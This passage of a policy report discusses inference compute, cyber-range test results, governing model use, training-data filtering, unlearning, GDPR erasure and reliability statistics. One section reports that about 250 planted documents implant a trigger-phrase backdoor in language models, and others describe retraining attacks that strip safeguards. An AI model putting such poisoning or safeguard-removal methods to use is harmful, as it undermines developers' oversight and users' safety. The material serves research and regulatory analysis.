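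The effect on other safety measures depends on where developers spend the extra compute. If they spend it at deployment, every user has to pay for it on every task. A company that needs 100 times as much inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model on the same chips, which reduces the model's initial impact. Stolen weights become less valuable because the thief still has to pay to run the model, and open-weight models become less useful and less worrying for the same reason. But deployment, unlike training, does not need one huge data centre, so export controls on chips and monitoring of large sites would cover less of it.

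Ord makes an exception for people who need a model to do only a few things very well, such as finding the information needed to obtain a biological weapon. Running costs hardly deter them, and spending more compute on each task lets more models perform well enough for their purposes. The exception matters most for open-weight models, because people can get the weights without stealing them. In hacking tests, AISI found that these models were closer to the frontier in 2026 than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months, but it cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps in frontier performance.

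If developers use the extra inference compute during training instead, the gains end up in the weights. For example, AlphaGo Zero played games against itself using search, then its developers trained the network to predict the moves that search had chosen, and the improved network guided the next round of search. A language model could in principle follow the same cycle, with long reasoning in place of search and distillation after each round. Anyone who used the model, stole its weights or downloaded them if they were open would then get the improvement without having to run long reasoning.

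This compute counts toward the EU threshold, but Ord worries that a company could greatly improve a model in private, because he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the model reaches the EU market. New York's law will partly fill this gap by requiring regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. When Ord wrote, it was unclear whether the cycle works for language models. He knew of no laboratory that had succeeded with it, and noted that xAI had spent roughly 10^26 FLOP on post-training Grok 4 without an obvious leap in performance.

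### Test results at different budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much the usual limits on tokens hide. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, making five runs per task with the correctness signal and five without. They then compared scores at the budgets that published tests normally allow with scores at larger ones:

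| Benchmark | Kind of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
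| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about one and a half more. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect large starting budgets. AISI found an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A large starting budget does not explain the HealthBench result, since the score barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

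The study also drew on AISI's hacking tests, which used even larger budgets. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 short exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. To illustrate what a small budget can miss, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 55% would require 1.25 billion tokens.

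A small token budget limits performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Researchers often summarise a model's ability by its time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with the trend in time horizons about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

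A low token limit can also distort comparisons between models. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model had reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures and another in 19%. A model that reaches the limit might have failed even with more tokens, so the tester can't tell whether it was incapable or only ran out of tokens. The same problem arose in the power electronics study, where one model passed only 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens because it reached the limit before it wrote anything.

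Using more compute is not always the best way to improve an agent's results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the budget. But on a defensive test, where agents investigate an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show whether Opus would have gained from a larger budget, but it does show that high token use doesn't mean an agent is capable. The study suggests that defensive work depends more on finding the right evidence than on using more compute.

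### The December 2026 cyber-range tests

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated company network. The earlier of its two ranges, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

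The harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

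The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Under those conditions, 12 successes in a row is a very consistent result, because a model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would achieve it in only about one in 20 sets of 12 attempts.

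The price weakens the reassuring part of Ord's argument about stolen weights. A thief who could run GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, at close to OpenAI's prices, would pay a few hundred dollars for an attempt on a network of this kind. Costs on that scale would limit a business serving millions of customers, but not a criminal with one target. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a larger budget does not always make up for a weaker model.

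### What a test can establish

A test result holds only for the compute budget used in the test. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is a minimum for what the model can do, and a user with more compute may do better. An attacker can spend everything on one task, while a tester has to divide the money among many tasks and repeated runs, so the tester often has less to spend on each task.

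An attacker also doesn't need a reliable model. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, an attack with a 2% chance of success costs about $500 per success, provided failures don't harm the attacker. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If every attempt has a 30% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

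Larger tests are affordable for now. At $10 a run, five runs on each of AISI's 71 short exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer tasks cost more, and some already need far more tokens. On one benchmark that asks models to rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that its predecessors could not. AISI's approach is to test at several budgets, report the full curve of performance against compute, and look for the point where extra compute stops helping. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but has no established method yet. Even a careful test's results will become outdated, because token prices keep falling and a hobbyist may later be able to afford a budget that only a government can afford this year.

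### Governing inference directly

A regulator could try to govern the use of models as well as their training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to do so. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or identifying the customer. Seven verify that the records are accurate, and seven enforce limits, such as filters on outputs, caps on the rate of use and a way to cut off a customer.

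Ansari rated each method by how close it is to use, based on published documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of the twenty methods. Two are near-term, including secure hardware that can attest which model ran. Two need years of research, including mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given output. One, metering energy for each request, is speculative. A second person independently rated a small sample of seven methods and agreed reasonably well, giving the same rating for five and differing by one step on the other two.

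The fifteen are a smaller achievement than they appear. A company that counts tokens for billing has the technology for a government reporting scheme, but not the scheme itself, and nobody outside the company can confirm its figures. Ansari therefore also asked how each method would fare against opponents in four roles (the developer, the organization running the model, the user, and a person who retrains the model or builds a scaffold around it) at three levels of ability.

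Most of the methods work best when the provider cooperates and the user is not very skilled. None is rated adequate against a state-level deployer, which has a government's resources and runs the model itself. Such a deployer can falsify the records because it controls the machines that produce them, and the proofs that would expose this are not ready. Retraining can remove safeguards built into the model, but checks that a provider runs outside the model can survive. Ansari's ratings cover only commercial services. A person who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no provider to count tokens, check their identity or close their account.

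Monitoring use also raises a stronger privacy objection than monitoring training. A report on a training run shows how one company used its chips, but a record of requests can reveal a patient's symptoms, a client's legal troubles or a firm's plans. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology, and treats this as a practical limit on what governments can require. Counting tokens without reading them is less intrusive but gives a regulator little information, since an honest programmer and a hacker may both use 50 million tokens in an afternoon. To tell them apart, someone usually has to read their requests.

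## Training data: what it puts into a model and what can be kept out

No provider can monitor an open-weight model on private hardware, so its developer has to limit the model's abilities before release. One way is to control its training data. A model trained without text about a weapon should be less able to explain how to build one. How well this works depends on what data the developer can get, what the law allows it to use, and how closely anyone can inspect the data.

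### What developers can get, use and inspect

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, and if the largest datasets doubled every year, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over four years.

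Developers who run short of text can reuse what they have, since training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as useful as training on new text. They can also have models write synthetic data, as GPT-4o did for phi-4. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It works less well when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, because rare kinds of text gradually disappear. Mixing synthetic text with human text largely avoids this problem. But synthetic data makes a dataset harder to trace, because the contents depend on what another model learned, possibly at another company.

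Much existing text may be unlawful to train on. EU copyright law lets developers copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. In the United States, legality depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Using personal data requires a separate legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

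Nobody can read a dataset as large as Olmo 3's, which has 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 150,000 years to read it. Developers therefore have to use software to inspect the data and accept the software's mistakes.

### Filtering out biological knowledge

*Deep Ignorance*, the largest open experiment on filtering training data for safety, tested whether a model could be kept from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from the unfiltered data, and others learned from filtered versions of it.

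The filter had two stages. A simple word search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of worrying vocabulary, and passed the other 91.6% without further checks. A small language model then classified each flagged document as dangerous or ordinary biology. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost under $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The second stage used 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. That share should fall for larger models trained on the same text, because the filter's computation depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained.

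The team also tried a stricter version that dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of those used in pretraining. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They had to fix the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. On a version that did not show the models all the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

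Other safeguards can produce similar scores, but they are easy to remove from an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles undid much of the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the excluded knowledge. The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the material that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the models with post-training safeguards did.

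Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker who could run one could probably run several more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be harder. The collection they used for the attacks and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the collection contained only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Filtering may therefore protect best against people who lack expertise, and least against a laboratory or government that already has such material.

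Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When given a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it well, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages for itself. Circuit breaking did help here, and the two methods worked better together than separately, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage. A person with a search engine can look up a simple fact without any model, but is less able to do a task that requires combining many papers. The experiment did not test such tasks.

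The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it has vetted. This would keep much of the dangerous knowledge outside the weights, while Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos now relies on safeguards around a model that has that knowledge.

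Filtering training data seems to work for keeping out knowledge, but not for preventing behaviour such as rudeness. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one such model and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They speculate that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime can emerge from almost any text. This explanation fits both their own results and the earlier ones. The evidence therefore only partly supports a law that would require developers to filter out "harmful content" in general.

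### Finer cuts and active suppression

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is a demanding test because medicine and biology overlap. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

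The benefit of filtering grew with model size. An ordinary model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model with token-level filtering to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token-level filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

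Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from a model's training data made the model better at learning to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. Removing whole medical documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

These results depend on the filter's accuracy. When the researchers deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but then the model gets worse overall. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, since a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

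In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Once every 50 training steps, they also showed the model some of the most medical of the removed text and adjusted the weights to make its predictions of that text worse. The table gives the results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a model trained on everything. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model.

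| Method | Medicine: added error | Biology: added error | General subjects: added error | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training (DETER) | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

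Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. In this experiment it reduced medical ability the most at first, but the loss was almost as easy to reverse as the loss from removing documents alone. Suppression during training lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering, and that advantage grew with each increase in model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.6 million words, or 0.01% of what the model read in training, and medical articles are free to download. On medical questions, as opposed to articles, the token-filtered model caught up with DETER by the end of a longer attack.

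These figures look much worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, which may require little more than picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested for knowledge of specific facts about a narrower subject, and their models were nearly seven times as large. No one has run both tests on one model. Until someone does, a regulator could reasonably believe that filtering makes misuse harder, but would have no good basis for saying how much harder.

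### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has tried data filtering on a model near the frontier. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

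*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a hard test in which the model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to take control of software such as the Linux kernel with its defences switched on. Filtering the training data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this reversed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57-point gain over Kimi K3.

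Filtering did much less here than in the biology experiment, probably for two reasons. Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, which had already learned about hacking from web text during pretraining, and filtered only the midtraining and reinforcement learning data. Hacking skill also comes from a wider range of material. Maier notes that Moonshot never set out to teach the model to hack, and that its hacking ability rose as the company trained it on more general programming. Finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, so a developer who removed everything relevant would have a poor programming model.

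AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much ability remained in the released model. On three new simulated networks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what open weights can do, which is a weaker promise than a harmless model. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and AISI's comparison with a model from June is consistent with that. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could get the missing few points from that model. When several companies publish weights, one company's restraint helps only to the extent that the others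 show the same restraint.

### Poisoned documents and the duty to vet data

Developers also have to worry about data poisoning, in which someone adds documents to a training set so that the model learns a hidden fault. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment on how many such documents an attacker would need. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and at every size about 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

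In one experiment, about 250 planted documents were enough to put a harmless fault into the largest model as well as the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. The planted text was about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. This contradicts the assumption many people had made that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets safer. The experiment did not establish whether 250 documents would also be enough for a more dangerous fault or a much larger model.

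If the result does carry over, checking a sample of the data would be almost useless. Suppose a dataset of 6 trillion tokens consists of 6 billion documents with 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents are poisoned. An inspector who examined a million documents at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A filter that flagged 1% of harmless documents would produce 60 million false alarms.

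Screening everything still makes the attack harder. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about

250 / (1 − *r*).

A filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000 documents, which are harder to place on the web unnoticed. But the attacker may be able to test documents against similar filters beforehand, so *r* could be lower in practice than in the developer's trials.

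A developer could not be confident of complying with a law that required training data to contain no poisoned documents, and an inspector could rarely prove a breach before the poisoning caused a visible fault. A duty to take precautions is more realistic. It could require the developer to record where each part of the data came from, screen the data, restrict sources that anyone can edit, and test the finished model for hidden faults. An inspector can check whether the developer took these steps, even if neither can be sure that the data is clean.

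### "Free of errors": Article 10 of the EU AI Act

EU legislators similarly changed their minds about data quality. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as hiring software and many medical devices. The 2021 draft required this data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody could comply with that requirement if it were taken literally. A set of a million medical images with 99.9% of its labels correct would be unusually good but would still contain a thousand errors.

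The final text from 2024 is less strict. Data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and developers need only make it complete and error-free "to the best extent possible" for the system's intended purpose. They may also combine several datasets to meet the standard. A hospital tool for adults no longer needs data on children, and a developer who has made every reasonable effort can comply even if some labels are wrong.

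The change made compliance possible but breaches harder to prove. Under the draft, an inspector needed to find only one error, but now has to show that the developer could have done better, which requires some idea of good practice for that kind of system. Technical standards can supply this, and courts in other fields often judge whether a precaution was reasonable, but the wording of Article 10 alone leaves many cases unsettled.

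Liza, a computer scientist at the University of East Anglia, argues in *Regulation for Systemic Artificial Intelligence Safety* that even the softer version may be impossible to meet. Liza compares choosing "sufficiently representative" data to Set Cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of overlapping groups that together include every item. Set Cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. On this view, a company that claims to comply is claiming to have solved an NP-hard problem.

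The argument has a gap, and the chapter leaves out the proof that might have closed it. Set Cover is hard because it requires finding the smallest selection, while Article 10 requires only a sufficient one, so a developer with too much data breaks no rule. A computer can easily check whether a dataset includes enough people from every relevant group by going through the records once and counting. Random sampling also works well without searching for the best subset. In a random sample of 10,000 people, any one group's share will usually be within one percentage point of its share in the population.

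If a law required training data to cover every combination of characteristics well, the number of combinations would soon become unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a patient smokes or has diabetes, produce 2^20 combinations, or just over a million. Thirty records for each would require more than 31 million patients, and some combinations might not exist. So someone has to decide which characteristics matter for the intended purpose, however much computing power is available.

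Liza's conclusion in the chapter is more moderate than the comparison suggests. Computer scientists handle hard problems by accepting approximate answers, which Liza likens to lawyers' use of reasonableness standards. On this view, "sufficiently" is workable as long as regulators explain what they will accept.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU and California also require developers to describe their training data. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can give a shorter list of domains. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. California's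 AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data.

Developers can clearly comply with disclosure rules, because they must know roughly what they trained on. The Allen Institute went much further and published Olmo 3's data, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, another open model, released an EU summary with the model. Leading companies have disclosed less. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the California law with brief statements about the broad kinds of sources they used. xAI sued to block the law just before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

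Outsiders have trouble checking summaries of training data without access to the data itself. An inspector could spot that a summary omits a website if the model recited pages from it, but a model can learn from a source without repeating it word for word.

The summaries also leave out much of what matters for safety. Copyright owners can use a list of domains to see whom to ask for payment, but the list doesn't show whether the developer removed dangerous biology from those domains. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but that none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well it had worked. Moonshot's announcement gave little information about its training data overall, but it did include scores with and without the filtering. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison.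 A regulator would learn more about risk from it than from a list of websites, and a company could supply it without disclosing its data, although training a second version of the model would be expensive.

### Erasing a person from a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company delete their personal data. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but a model has no separate record of a person to delete, because whatever it learned about them is spread over billions of weights along with everything else.

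Regulators have disagreed about whether the right applies to the weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that this depends on the model, particularly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist inside an AI system.

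The sure way to erase something from a model is to retrain the model without it. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to act on an erasure request, or three in complicated cases. Olmo 3 Think took 56 days and about $2.75 million to train and test. Retraining it every month would cost $33 million a year, and each run would start before the last one had finished. A frontier developer would pay far more. Companies could divide the data among several smaller models and retrain only the affected one, but this tends to reduce quality, and they don't build large language models this way.

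Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi easily undid its effects in their experiment. Rathi and Radford found that a leading unlearning method lost robustness faster than filtering did as models grew. In their largest model, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much text to undo the unlearning as to undo the filtering of medical tokens.

Those tests set a higher standard than most erasure requests would, because they involved a whole field of knowledge and an attacker who could retrain the model on it. A person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating an old address may be satisfied if ordinary users can no longer get it, and a provider that keeps its weights private can block the address in the model's outputs within hours. But blocking only conceals the address, and the legal term is erasure. A regulator who asks the model for the address and gets no answer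 cannot tell whether it has been erased or only blocked.

Regulators can order a company to delete an entire model rather than remove specific information from it. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. An inspector can check compliance with such an order fairly easily, and the threat of one gives companies a strong reason to check their data before training. But deleting a model with hundreds of millions of users would be out of proportion to one person's request. For most requests, it is more practical to block the information now and remove it from the next model's training data. If the weights are already public, neither step affects the copies that other people have downloaded.

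## The data needed to show that a system is safe

To apply safety rules, developers, auditors and regulators also need data on how a finished system behaves, such as test results, accident records and logs of its use. This data can be scarce even when training data is plentiful. A carmaker can have years of road video to train on and still not know how often its driverless car will kill someone. An employer with a million job applications on file may not know the race of any applicant, which makes it hard to check a hiring system for racial bias.

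### What a clean record proves

The rarer a failure is, the more trials a tester needs to show that it is rare. The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that *n* independent trials pass without a failure. To find the highest failure rate *f* that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

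*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, a run without failures would occur no more than about 5% of the time. This is weak assurance for a chatbot that answers a million questions a day, since a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures daily. If the test produces one failure, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*n*.

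*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10^−8) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

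Less demanding questions need far fewer miles, and more demanding ones need far more:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

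In the last row, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, the same 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years. The death rate for human drivers also changes in the meantime. In the US, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.20 in 2024, slightly worse than in 2013.

### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not feasibly show that life-critical software was reliable enough. For programs such as flight controls, designers wanted a probability of failure of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this standard fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years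 for the first failure.

They examined several ways around the problem, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs had cut one program's failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the fitted trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, and that bug would hardly ever cause one.

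Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but for a system this reliable that would take as long as testing the whole system.

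Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run it in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Many ordinary AI systems are easier to test than flight controls. A hospital can run a program that reads scans on thousands of stored images in an afternoon, and nobody expects it to be wrong only once in a billion scans. With 2,000 scans whose correct diagnosis is known, the hospital can measure an error rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. Where someone can establish the right answers, a shortage of test data is therefore a poor excuse for not knowing a program's everyday error rate,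 though it is a much better excuse for not knowing how often the program will do something disastrous.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

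| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is imprecise, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%. For injuries, Waymo has therefore answered the question that Kalra and Paddock thought would take a test fleet years to answer.

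It is still unclear whether Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely show a lower rate at 95% confidence. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

The comparison is also limited to streets in cities that get little snow, and it leaves out motorways. The cars drive only on roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human figures come from police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the first row but not in the other two, which probably make human drivers look safer than they are. However, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

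Waymo also pools miles driven on different software versions. Strictly, each new version starts with no miles, and a company that updated its software every month could never gather 275 million miles on one version. Waymo therefore uses other grounds to decide whether to release a version, including simulation and a written safety case, which sets out the evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked. Anyone can repeat the analysis, because Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator and publishes its mileage.

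### Testing for discrimination

Discrimination by a hiring program is harder to observe than a crash. To find out whether the program rejects more qualified Black applicants than white ones, an auditor has to know each applicant's race and whether the applicant was qualified. Employers often don't know applicants' race, and they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. A law can require an audit, as New York City's does for some hiring tools, without making the necessary data available.

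The GDPR generally forbids companies to process data about race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. An auditor who relies on consent gets this data only from volunteers, who may differ from the other applicants. Data about a person's sex is subject only to the less strict ordinary rules on personal data.

Disparities are harder to detect in small groups. If a program selects 30% of the 50 applicants from a minority group, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a serious disparity. With 1,000 applicants, the margin falls below three points.

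Auditors sometimes guess race from names and addresses instead. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the guess is right 80% of the time, whatever the program decided about the applicant. Each guessed group then contains 20% of people from the other, and the measured gap between them is

(0.8 − 0.2) × true gap,

so a real difference of ten percentage points looks like six. An auditor who knows the accuracy of the guesses can correct for this, but to know it the auditor needs some people's actual race.

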